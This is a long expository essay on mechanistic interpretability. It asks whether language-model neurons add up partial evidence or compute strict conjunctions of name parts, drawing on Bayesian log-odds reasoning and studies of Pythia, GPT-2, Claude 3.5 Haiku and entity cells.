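*Minimizing Binding Errors Using Learned Conjunctive Features* (Mel and Fiser, 2000) studies a related problem in vision. Its detectors respond to combinations of features anywhere in an image. Such a system doesn't need to separate the objects in a scene first, but parts of different objects can together activate the detectors for an object that isn't there. This is a form of the binding problem, the problem of tracking which features belong together.

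Mel and Fiser used text as a test domain, with words as the objects to recognise. Suppose a system recognises "cart" by its adjacent letter pairs, "ca", "ar" and "rt". The text "cat art" contains all three, so the system detects "cart" even if it applies a strict AND to the pairs. Detectors for three adjacent letters would avoid this error, because "cat art" doesn't contain "car". They would still detect "cart" in "car art", which contains both "car" and "art".

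Mel and Fiser derived a mathematical model of how recognition depends on four quantities: the number of objects to distinguish, the number of features in the system, the complexity of each object, and the amount of clutter (other material in view). A much simpler calculation illustrates three of these. It assumes that each item of clutter has a 1% chance of containing any given feature, that all these chances are independent, and that the system reports a word when all of that word's features are present. The table gives the expected number of false detections if the system knows 1,000 words, none of which is in view.

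| Features per word | 10 items of clutter | 100 items of clutter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 255 |
| 6 | 0.0008 | 65 |

For words with three features, ten times as much clutter raises the number of false detections from about one to 255. Requiring more features reduces the errors, but much less in heavy clutter, where most features are present somewhere. Doubling the number of known words doubles the expected number of errors. The calculation does not include the extra features that more complex objects add to the clutter.

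Real text violates the independence assumption because some letter combinations are much more common than others and many tend to occur together. After Mel and Fiser corrected for both effects, their model fitted the recognition rates in simulations well across a wide range of clutter, word lengths and numbers of features.

They then used the model to choose the features, with an algorithm that repeatedly added the combinations most likely to distinguish the objects from their cluttered backgrounds. The resulting sets were compact, with little correlation between features, and most of the combinations had only a few elements. A small combination can help identify many different words, but it is also more likely than a large one to appear in the clutter by chance.

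## When is adding up evidence the right rule?

Firing on a partial match can be correct. Some cues define the answer, as the two parts of a name do, but others are only evidence for it, as a symptom is evidence for a disease. When the cues are only evidence, a weighted sum can be the best possible rule, and probability theory gives the right weights.

### Evidence in log-odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. A cue's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the cue if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the cue are the prior odds (the odds before seeing it) multiplied by this ratio.

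Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 99 and there are two cues, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. The first cue raises the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. If the cues are independent given the answer, the second multiplies the odds by 10 again, so two weak cues rightly bring the estimate to 100 to 99, or about even. Independence given the answer means that the presence of one cue doesn't affect the chance of the other, either among the true cases or among the false ones.

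Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log ratio of cue 1 + log ratio of cue 2

With natural logarithms, the example becomes −4.595 + 2.303 + 2.303, or about 0.01. Both *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012) and *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) call the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence".

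This sum has the same form as a unit's pre-activation, with the prior in the bias. Lowe, Earle and colleagues note in *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) that a linear layer performs exactly this operation. The logistic function then converts the log-odds into a probability. McClelland points out in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* (2013) that logistic units compute Bayesian probabilities exactly if their weights and biases are the logarithms of the right quantities.

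Absent cues are evidence too. An input of 0 adds nothing to a unit's sum, so the bias has to include the evidence from every cue being absent, and each weight has to undo that when its cue is present. A derivation in *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) leads to these formulas:

weight = log ratio if the cue is present − log ratio if it is absent

bias = log prior odds + the log ratios of all cues if absent

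The next table applies them to two kinds of cue, both with a ratio of 10 when present. The last three columns give the probability that the hypothesis is true.

| Cue appears in | Weight | Bias | No cues | One cue | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of true cases, 1% of false | 2.40 | −4.79 | 0.8% | 8.4% | 50.3% |
| 90% of true cases, 9% of false | 4.51 | −9.01 | 0.01% | 1.1% | 50.3% |

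In the second row, one cue alone barely changes the probability, because the absence of the other almost cancels it out. The sum behaves more like an AND when the cues appear more reliably in cases where the hypothesis is true. If a cue appears in every such case, its absence rules the hypothesis out, and no finite weight is large enough to represent that.

The same rule can work for graded cues. Suppose each cue's reading is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and its mean is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. For two independent cues, the total log ratio is then (first + last − 1)/σ², which is the pre-activation of the Michael Jordan neuron divided by σ². If every name in a text matched both parts of "Michael Jordan" or neither, and the two cases were equally common, the neuron would fire exactly when Michael Jordan was the more likely answer. Two cues at 0.7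 would be as good evidence as one at 1.4 and one at 0, so it would be right to treat them the same. But texts also mention people who share only one of the two names, so the neuron makes avoidable errors.

When a unit should fire depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the unit should fire only when the probability is at least 90%. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* uses this threshold in an example about pregnancy tests, where the log-odds must reach log(0.9/0.1), or 2.197. If the prior odds are 1 to 99, two cues with a likelihood ratio of 10 each raise the probability to only about 50%, but a third raises it to 91%.

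The sum overstates the evidence if the cues repeat each other. If the second cue appears exactly when the first does, it adds no information, and the odds should stay at 10 to 99. Training can correct this particular error by giving each cue half the weight.

### Tolerance of missing cues

Adding is useful in practice because one missing or misspelt cue doesn't decide the result by itself. Suppose five independent cues each appear in 90% of true cases and 9% of false ones, and the prior odds are still 1 to 99. The table shows the expected results for 100 true cases and 9,900 false ones.

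| Rule | True cases found | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five cues | 59 | 0.06 | 41 |
| At least four | 92 | 3 | 11 |
| At least three | 99 | 63 | 64 |

Adding up the log-odds gives the middle rule, because the probability of a true case is 11% with three cues and 92% with four. A strict AND almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses 41 of the 100 true cases. The strict DNA rules that Towell and Shavlik started from also failed because they missed true cases. Accepting a partial match also makes it possible to recognise a person's name despite a typing error, and some neurons in language models do still respond to misspelt names.

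### Evidence for one answer and conditions that must all hold

The log-odds sum assumes that all cues bear on a single hypothesis. It doesn't give the probability that two uncertain conditions both hold. Suppose that in a badly scanned text, the first name is Michael with probability 99% and the surname is Jordan with probability 10%. If the two are independent, the probability of "Michael Jordan" is 0.99 × 0.10, or 9.9%. Adding the two log-odds, 4.60 and −2.20, gives 2.40, which corresponds to 92%, because the strong evidence for the first name outweighs the evidence against the surname.

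Lowe and colleagues show that the log-odds of such an AND are usually close to the smaller of the two conditions' log-odds, which is −2.20 here. When both conditions are unlikely, the sum is a better approximation. A detector for conditions that must all hold should therefore usually base its output on its weakest cue, however strong the others are.

### Names whose parts carry no information

Independence can also fail in a way that changing the weights can't fix. Suppose there are 100 known people, all mentioned equally often, with 100 different first names and 100 different surnames. Each stranger has a first name and a surname picked at random from the same two lists.

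"Michael" is then the first name in 1% of mentions of known people and 1% of mentions of strangers. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it carries no information about whether the person is known. The same is true of every other first name and surname. The pair "Michael Jordan" makes up 1 in 100 mentions of known people but 1 in 10,000 mentions of strangers, a ratio of 100. The mixture "Michael Duncan" never refers to a known person, so its ratio is 0.

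| Input | Ratio from multiplying the parts | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 × 1 = 1 | 100 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

Only the combination of first and last name helps distinguish known people from strangers. If the two groups are equally common, adding the separate weights of evidence from the first and last names leaves every full name with a 50% probability of belonging to a known person. A detector for the exact pairs would be right 99.5% of the time, failing only on the 1% of strangers who share a known person's full name.

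A single additive unit can do only a little better than the separate ratios suggest. The numbering trick described earlier, which accepts every known name and half of the mixtures, is right about 75% of the time. No other choice of weights does better, because there is a limit on how few mixtures a unit can accept. Adding works if an earlier layer detects the pairs, because each pair is then a cue with its own ratio.

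The calculation changes for a distinctive first name. Suppose one of the 100 known people is called Beyoncé, and only 1 stranger in 100,000 has that name. The first name alone then has a ratio of 1,000, which raises the probability that the person is one of the known people from 1% to 91%. If a text omits the surname, a unit that fires on "Beyoncé" will usually be right.

This guess can still be reasonable when the surname is wrong, if writers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose that in 1% of mentions of known people, the writer substitutes a random surname from the other 99 on the list. "Beyoncé Jordan" then has a ratio of about 10 to 1 in favour of a known person, because a slip is more likely than a stranger with such a rare first name. "Michael Duncan" has a ratio of about 1 to 100, because strangers called Michael are common, so tolerating the wrong surname there would be a mistake.

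### Failed ANDs and bets that lost

In the first example, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and each of the two cues has a likelihood ratio of 10, so 199 inputs with both cues contain on average 100 true cases and 99 false ones. A unit that fires on all of them raises 99 false alarms, while one that stays off misses 100 true cases. If both errors are equally bad, firing is the better policy, and each false alarm results from a reasonable decision given the evidence. The unit would need further evidence to avoid these false alarms without missing true cases.

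In the example without writing mistakes, a false alarm on "Michael Duncan" means the unit failed to compute AND. The input contained enough information to rule out a known person, but the unit lost that information by scoring the first and last names separately.

A single false alarm isn't enough to tell which kind it is. One has to collect many inputs with the same cues and measure how often the hypothesis is true among them. That frequency depends on where the inputs come from. If true cases become ten times rarer, with prior odds of 1 to 999, the same two cues justify a probability of only 9%. A unit's response to partial evidence can therefore be justified on its training data and unjustified elsewhere, and which responses it learns depends on what reduces error on those data.

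### A diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Adding up evidence suits medical diagnosis because few patients have every symptom of a disease. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a textbook example. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

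Features for preeclampsia were active even though the prompt didn't contain the word. Pregnancy features contributed most to them, followed by blood pressure features, and the other findings contributed less. Features for rival diagnoses, such as gallbladder disease, were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

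The experiment shows that the preeclampsia features influenced the answer, but it is weaker evidence that only some of the findings would have been enough to activate them. The tracing method holds attention patterns fixed and writes each feature's pre-activation as a sum of contributions, so a strict AND built from a high threshold would also appear as a sum. To distinguish a strict AND from a rule that accepts partial evidence, researchers would have to remove findings from the prompt one at a time. Pregnancy is the most interesting finding to remove, because preeclampsia occurs only during pregnancy or soon after birth. A good detector should require it, however many symptoms are present.

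Another of the team's examples looks more like a partial match. A woman had developed a sudden, severe headache at the gym, which suggests bleeding around the brain. Features for symptoms of meningitis also became active, partly because of the headache, although meningitis was unlikely. This could still be reasonable, since a doctor might want to keep a dangerous illness in mind even when it is unlikely.

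### The additive motif in factual recall

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) give the classic account of addition in factual recall in *Summing Up The Facts*. They mainly studied Pythia 2.8B, using prompts such as "Fact: Kobe Bryant plays the sport of". The answer has to fit both the subject, Kobe Bryant, and the relation, playing a sport.

They found that different parts of the model supply these two kinds of evidence. Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of facts about it, such as "basketball" and "NBA". Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of many sports, whoever the subject is. A third group does both, and the MLP layers also raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation. "Basketball" gets the highest score because both kinds of evidence raise it. Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif, in which several different contributions,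 often insufficient alone, add up to the right answer.

The subject heads can promote irrelevant facts. One of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Such errors usually have little effect because the model's final step, the softmax, turns the scores of all possible next tokens into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In an invented example, the subject adds 8 to the scores of "basketball" and 20 other facts, and the relation adds 8 to those of "basketball" and 20 other sports. "Basketball" then has a score of 16 and its 40 rivals have 8 each, so its probability among these tokens is 98.7%. With contributions of 5 instead of 8, it would be 79%.

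Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the motif with divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 if a number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a bias subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, so this sum is also an exact AND. They suggest models tend to use such solutions because combining several simple circuits takes fewer steps than building one complex circuit. Their evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens.

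Later work has found similar patterns. In an 18-layer model, Anthropic's researchers found separate paths to "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" and from "plays the sport of". Suppressing either path greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but affected the other path less. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that in GPT-2 small, additive connections contributed more to the output than connections that worked like AND or OR.

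Addition also describes how whole models respond to examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers typical of a personality, such as a narcissistic one. They also pushed its activations towards that personality by adding a fixed vector. They modelled the log-odds of an in-character answer as the sum of a prior, a term for the examples and a term proportional to the size of the push. At push strengths left out of the fit, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama's average behaviour. However, the evidence from the examples grew more slowly than their number. It would have grown in proportion if the examples had been independent and of equal weight. The pattern also broke down under very strong pushes.

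*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026), the newest study of factual recall, finds both addition and a step that isn't additive. It uses facts that change over time. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should be followed by "Real Madrid", and the same prompt with 2020 by "Juventus". Information about the year reaches the answer by two routes, one through the tokens of the player's name and the other directly to the last token of the prompt. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui opened each route alone and then both together, and measured how much the right answer's score rose relative to the score of an answer for another year. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the separate gains added up to within 5% of the joint gain. In a fourth, they added up to 7% less than the joint gain.

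The two routes also help the models tolerate missing information somewhat. In 73–82% of the cases where at least one route helped, each route helped on its own. But both carry the same cue, the year, so they are not independent evidence in the sense of Bayes' rule. The tests covered only English prompts that began with the year and that the models answered correctly.

A year alone barely helps to choose between Real Madrid and Juventus, much as "Michael" alone gives no information in the example of the 100 names. The useful cue is the year combined with the player. To test whether the first route simply adds a general signal for the year to the player's representation, Niwa and colleagues estimated such a signal from other subjects. The estimated signal reproduced at most about a quarter of the real representation's effect, so the change was mostly specific to the player.

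## Do language models add up the parts of a name or test for the combination?

Language models appear to do both, in different layers. In Pythia 2.8B, the model studied most closely on this question, the first two layers roughly add up the parts of a name, and the next few gradually turn the sum into something specific to the combination.

If a model responds to "Michael Jordan" with "basketball", it may have tested for the full name, or each part may have supplied half of the evidence. The model's answers alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers have to measure what happens inside the model for names that share one part with "Michael Jordan" and for names that share neither.

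### Non-linear excess

The non-linear excess measures how much more a unit responds to two cues together than their separate effects predict:

excess = E(both) − E(surname only) − E(first name only) + E(neither)

E is the unit's average response. For Michael Jordan, "surname only" covers names such as Keith Jordan, "first name only" covers names such as Michael Smith, and "neither" covers all names without Michael or Jordan. The last term corrects for the unit's baseline, since many neurons have an average activation far from zero. Without this term, the formula would add the baseline once but subtract it twice. Google DeepMind used this measure in its study of athletes' names.

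| Response | Both | First name only | Surname only | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: first + last | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| first + last − 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| ReLU(first + last − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(first + last − 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In a sum, "Michael" adds the same amount whether or not "Jordan" follows, so the excess is always 0. The input to the Michael Jordan neuron's ReLU is a sum, so it has no excess. The neuron's excess comes entirely from the ReLU replacing −1 with 0 for names that contain neither part.

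The excess doesn't always match the logical label. The ReLU neuron that computes OR with a bias of 0 outputs 2, 1, 1 and 0, so its excess is 0 rather than −1. A unit can also have a positive excess without being a strict detector. The unit in the last row has an excess of 0.5 but still fires on Michael Smith, so identifying a strict detector also requires checking the single-cue responses.

The scale of measurement also matters, because a model's final probabilities can suggest an AND even if the underlying scores only add up. In the earlier example of two cues that each appear in 10% of true cases and 1% of false ones, the log-odds add exactly. But the probability is 50.3% with both cues, 8.4% with only one and 0.8% with neither, so both together raise it by about 34 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects.

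### Corrupting and restoring one input at a time

Researchers can also change a model's internal activations while it runs. In a corrupting test, the model processes a normal text, and the researchers replace one activation with its value from an altered text. In a restoring test, the model processes the altered text, and the researchers replace one activation with its value from the normal text.

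Chen and colleagues showed that each test alone misses one kind of connection. In their toy model, two attention heads feed into one unit. The first head always contributes 1, and the second contributes 1.5 in the additive version and 1 otherwise. The table shows the unit's output when a test changes the first head.

| Type of unit | Both inputs normal | First input corrupted | Both inputs corrupted | First input restored |
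|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Corrupting one input of an AND switches the unit off, but if both inputs are corrupted, restoring one does nothing because the other is still missing. With an OR, corrupting one input does nothing because the other is enough, while restoring one switches the unit on. Additive units respond to both tests. Researchers who only corrupt inputs will overlook ORs, and those who only restore them will overlook ANDs. A search that tests connections one after another may still find one of the two inputs, but which one it finds depends on the order.

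The non-linear excess equals the drop from corrupting the first input minus the rise from restoring it. The drop is E(both) − E(second only), and the rise is E(first only) − E(neither). In the table, the excess is 1 − 0 = 1 for the AND, 0 − 1 = −1 for the OR and 1 − 1 = 0 for the additive unit.

Chen and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-2 small, using tasks such as continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They labelled a connection as part of an AND if only corrupting revealed it, as part of an OR if only restoring did, and as additive if both did. The labels predicted what happened when they removed more connections. Removing two inputs of an AND did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one input of an OR did little damage, and removing two additive inputs did much more than removing one. ANDs usually joined components with different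 functions, while ORs joined components with the same function, which could replace each other.

It's less clear how common each type is. One search method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive connections, while another found far more additive ones. Some additive connections also get the wrong label if one test keeps many more connections than the other. Although the sentence contains names, the model only has to work out which one is repeated, not recognise a person from a first name and a surname.

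### Athletes' names in Pythia 2.8B

The most detailed evidence on full names is the athlete study that Google DeepMind published in December 2023. It used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, selected from a larger set because Pythia gave their correct sport a probability above 50%. This threshold makes lucky guesses less likely but doesn't rule them out. The prompt began with an example about golf to avoid favouring any of the three sports.

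The team then replaced as much of the model as it could with simpler parts. A linear classifier could replace all layers from layer 16 onwards with 98% accuracy. The attention layers from layer 2 onwards were largely unnecessary for looking up the sport, so the team replaced their outputs with averages. For names of two tokens, this left a sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, five MLP layers (layers 2 to 6) and the classifier. This reduced model predicted the right sport for 86% of the athletes.

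The reduced model is useful for studying AND because its input is a sum. Any response specific to a full name must therefore arise in the five MLP layers.

In the full model, a conjunction could arise even earlier, because an attention head can copy a first name more strongly if it matches the surname. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence of such matching. For each current token, it ranks earlier tokens by how strongly a head's weights direct attention to them. For "Jackson", one head ranks "Michael" first and "Peter" second, and "Jesse" is also in the top four. For "Obama", the same head ranks "Michelle" third, while two others rank "Barack" third. But Pythia can find an athlete's sport almost as well without this matching. When Google DeepMind fixed the attention from surname to first name at its average strength for all two-token names,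 accuracy fell only a little further.

### Does a single neuron compute the AND?

Google DeepMind tested two explanations of what the five layers do. In single-step detection, each of many neurons computes an AND of the name's parts by itself, like the Michael Jordan neuron, and outputs all the facts the model has stored about the person. In hash-and-lookup, the earliest of the five layers turn each name into a vector that has little in common with the vectors of other names, even those that share a part with it. Later layers use this vector to look up facts about the person. Hash-and-lookup is named after hash functions, which turn even similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated.

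Hashing would get around the swap argument, because later neurons would no longer be adding up the original name parts.

Three experiments are evidence against single-step detection, in which each neuron works directly from the name's parts. If neurons worked this way, the five layers wouldn't depend on one another's results. But replacing what one MLP layer passes to another with its average lowered performance significantly, especially for connections from layer 2. This isn't conclusive, because layer 2 might just make the same change to every name, and later layers might rely on that change.

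The second experiment used nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia can correctly complete, including his sport, college, team and shirt number. If the same neurons recognised him and then supplied all these facts, disabling a neuron should affect all nine to a similar degree. But the effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the year he entered the NBA and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

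The third experiment used the non-linear excess. A neuron can have a high excess without computing an AND itself, because it may pass on the result of an earlier AND. So the team measured what share of each neuron's excess arose in its own GELU rather than being present already in its pre-activation. This share would be 100% for the Michael Jordan neuron and 0% for a neuron that only passes on an earlier result. The median share was about 23% among neurons that directly influence the attention head that reads off the sport.

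Layers before these neurons had therefore already computed much of the conjunction. The measurement involved many subjective choices about which neurons to include and how to combine the results, but the result held up when the team varied them. Some of the neurons also amplify information about the sport that is already present, so they would score low under any explanation.

### Evidence for a gradual conjunction

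The strict version of hash-and-lookup also failed. If the early layers only scrambled names, a classifier trained on their output couldn't identify the sports of athletes it hadn't seen. The team trained classifiers on 80% of the names and tested them on the other 20%. The classifiers' accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The model therefore builds up information about the sport from early on.

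The team also compared known names with unknown combinations of the same parts. They paired every one-token first name in their data with every one-token surname, and measured the length of the vector that each MLP layer added. The vectors were longer for known names, whereas pure hashing would produce no such difference.

This is the study's most direct evidence on mixtures, and it suggests that the model responds differently to them. It's weaker evidence for a conjunction than it looks, because pairing every first name with every surname makes rare first names appear as often as common ones, while common first names appear more often among real athletes. If the layers respond more strongly to common names, part of the difference could come from the individual names rather than the combinations. Comparing each known name with mixtures of the same parts, with each part appearing equally often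 in both groups, would remove this problem. The result is also an average, so it doesn't show how many individual mixtures produce responses as strong as those to known names.

The team also tested directly whether the outputs for two players add up to the same total as the outputs for their mixtures, as the sum rule requires. The outputs of most MLP layers were 60–70% of the way from following this rule to breaking it completely. The figure was slightly lower for layer 2 than for layers 3 to 6.

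The activation vector as a whole changed more slowly, from about 30% of the way after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6, because each layer adds its output to the vector without removing what is already there. The original sum of the two names therefore remains part of the vector, and a later unit can still respond to "Michael" alone, even though the vector also contains information specific to Michael Jordan.

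These results suggest that the first two of Pythia's 32 layers roughly add up the parts of the name, and that layers 2 to 6 form most of the conjunction, in several steps and never completely. Attention heads in much later layers then seem to extract the sport and move it to the end of the prompt, where it adds to the evidence from "plays the sport of". The additive pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found in the same model concerns this last stage, so it's compatible with an earlier AND over the parts of the name.

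### The baseball neuron

Although the conjunction was spread over many neurons, the team found one in layer 5 that was much easier to interpret. It was more active on a random baseball player than on a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. When the team fixed this neuron at its average value, the model's prediction error on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284.

The baseball neuron partly amplifies what earlier layers have already found. Its input weights resemble the direction it adds to the activation vector, so some signs of baseball in its input lead to more of the same in its output. But the neuron also uses other information about the athletes. When the team removed this direction and two others that raise the score of "baseball", it could still separate the two groups 83% of the time.

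It also responds to text unrelated to baseball. On Wikipedia text, it was active on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The 89% figure applies only to choosing between athletes from three sports, which is much easier than detecting baseball in any text.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem with several neurons that seemed to recognise particular types of athletes. The neurons' average activation on each token showed that most responded to anything related to a sport, including the athletes' names. The apparent hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

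### Compound words

Gurnee and colleagues also searched the Pythia models for neurons that recognise compound words such as "social security" and "prime factors". These pose the same problem as names, because the two words together mean something that neither means alone. For each of 21 compounds, they looked for neurons that fired on the full compound but not on word pairs containing just one of its words. They found many that separated the two groups almost perfectly.

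The neurons looked like good ANDs on this narrow test, but they also fired on many unrelated phrases in a much larger sample of text. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Sometimes an unrelated phrase produced a stronger response than the intended compound.

Adding up the activations of several neurons solved much of this problem. Three neurons in the same layer all fired on "social security", but each also fired on different, unrelated inputs. Their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample. The network can therefore combine both methods, since individual neurons detect the word pair imperfectly and adding up their outputs makes the detection more reliable.

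This works well because only one pair of words can end at any given token. If the current pair is "social security", it can't also be "prime factors", so a neuron never has to represent both at once. A word pair is also clearly either present or absent, and the neuron can detect it from just the current token and a copy of the previous one. The boundary is much less clear when recognising that a text is in French, which may require adding up many small pieces of evidence.

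Neurons in early layers also had larger input weights and more negative biases than those in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues expected this pattern if many neurons jointly detect word pairs, because large weights let the right pair exceed the high threshold set by a negative bias.

Names are harder than these compounds because their mixtures are more likely to occur. If a neuron adds up its inputs and fires for both "prime factors" and "International Coven", it must also fire for at least one of "prime Coven" and "International factors". Neither phrase is likely to appear in ordinary text, so the error does almost no harm. But mixing "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" gives "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", which are plausible names of real people. The tests on compound words compared each compound with phrases that shared one of its words, but didn't compare pairs of compounds with their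 mixtures.

### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for single neurons that recognise people. They call such neurons "entity cells", after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They searched seven models for an entity cell for each of 200 popular people, places, organisations and other subjects.

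For each subject, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation on the last token of the name. They expressed each activation relative to that neuron's usual range on 399 general prompts. They then chose the neuron with the highest value of

(average activation)² / (standard deviation across prompts)

This favours neurons that respond strongly to the name whatever the prompt asks about it. The search covered all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but 99% of the chosen neurons were in the first six.

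To test whether these neurons matter, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by negative numbers. With a multiplier of −3, a score for Qwen's recall of facts about Barack Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, suppression greatly reduced recall of the neuron's own subject without disrupting the model more generally.

The researchers also tested whether activating a cell could replace the name. They changed questions such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" to "Who is the spouse of X?" and gave X an average representation of all the subjects. They then activated the cell for Obama at that position. They used 109 questions for which a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens when the question contained the real name.

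| Representation of X | Correct answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| Average of all subjects | 1.8% |
| Average plus the correct cell | 63.3% |
| Average plus another subject's cell | 1.8% |

Using one cell worked almost as well as using several, restoring knowledge of 41 out of 79 subjects compared with 42. The 63.3% is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried different activation strengths for each subject and kept the best one.

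This seems to conflict with the athlete study, in which different facts about Michael Jordan depended on different neurons. But the two studies used different models and subjects, and Yona and colleagues chose especially popular subjects. A model may be able to use a separate neuron for some of the most famous people, but not for everyone. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, which has 5 million neurons, probably has information about more people than it has neurons.

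The evidence is also much weaker in other models. The table shows how many cells passed the suppression test and how many of those also passed an activation test.

| Model | Passed suppression test | Also passed activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

After Qwen2.5 was trained further to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 subjects kept the same cell. The results for Qwen3-8B were more mixed.

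Despite the low numbers for Llama, its individual neurons can be important in other tasks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on tests of matching verbs to their subjects. On most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the strength of one neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital. They didn't look for neurons that recognise people's names, however.

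### Do entity cells require the full name?

Suppressing or activating an entity cell shows what its output does, but not which inputs activate it. The cell could add up partial evidence from a first name and a surname and still control access to all the model's stored facts about a person. Yona and colleagues didn't test mixtures, so their results don't show whether entity cells compute a strict AND.

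Many of the subjects, including places such as Paris and Japan, have one-word names, so they don't require an AND of separate words. Cells for 26 of the 48 people passed the suppression test, but 11 of those 26 people also have one-word names, such as Peter and Thor. The cells for Michael Jackson and Will Smith would be good to test on mixed names, because the parts of both names are common. If the Will Smith cell is a strict detector, it should stay off for both "Will Jackson" and "Michael Smith".

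Some subjects share a neuron, which suggests that it may respond to only part of a name. The same neuron in layer 2 ranked first for both "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", but it passed the suppression test only for Troy. The simplest explanation is that it responds to the word "Troy" and contributes little to the model's answers about Helen. "Madrid" and the football club "Atlético de Madrid" also share a neuron, which passed the test for both. Because the researchers measured each neuron on the last token of the name, their method could easily select one that responds mainly to the last word.

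The same cell usually came first for misspelt versions of "Barack Obama". The cell for the FBI was also the same when the organisation's full name was used, and the cell for Paris was the same for the city's name in several languages. The other model families were less consistent, and the chosen cell stayed the same in 30–50% of such tests.

A unit that tolerates misspellings could be using either method. If it adds up evidence, it can accept a misspelt first name when the surname is clear. But earlier parts of the model could also correct the spelling before a strict AND checks both names. A unit that fires on "Barak Obama" but not on "Michelle Obama" would have to distinguish a misspelt first name from a wrong one, and no fixed threshold on the number of matching letters would do this for all names.

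### What weakly active features respond to

If a feature adds up evidence and applies a threshold, inputs that barely cross the threshold should activate it weakly. Many features from sparse autoencoders do become less specific when they are weakly active. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature in the small language model SmolLM2-135M that responds to documentation inside Python code. The feature came from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature fired only in this kind of text, but at lower levels it also fired in many texts unrelated to code.

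*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found the same pattern in a feature that helps a model repeat the word "board". The feature is active when the current word appeared earlier in the text, followed by "board". Its strong activations almost always fitted this description, but many weaker ones did not.

There are three likely reasons. Some of the weaker activations came from approximate repetitions, which partially matched the pattern but which the researchers' simple rule had not counted. The autoencoder also had only about 16,000 features, far fewer than the model probably uses, so it may have represented missing features as combinations of others. Finally, some weak activations may be interference from unrelated features. Only the first reason involves partial evidence for what the feature detects, so a weak activation on "Michael Duncan" isn't necessarily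 a partial match to "Michael Jordan".

Most of the "board" feature's total activation still came from genuine repetitions, so its weak false alarms may have little effect on later layers.

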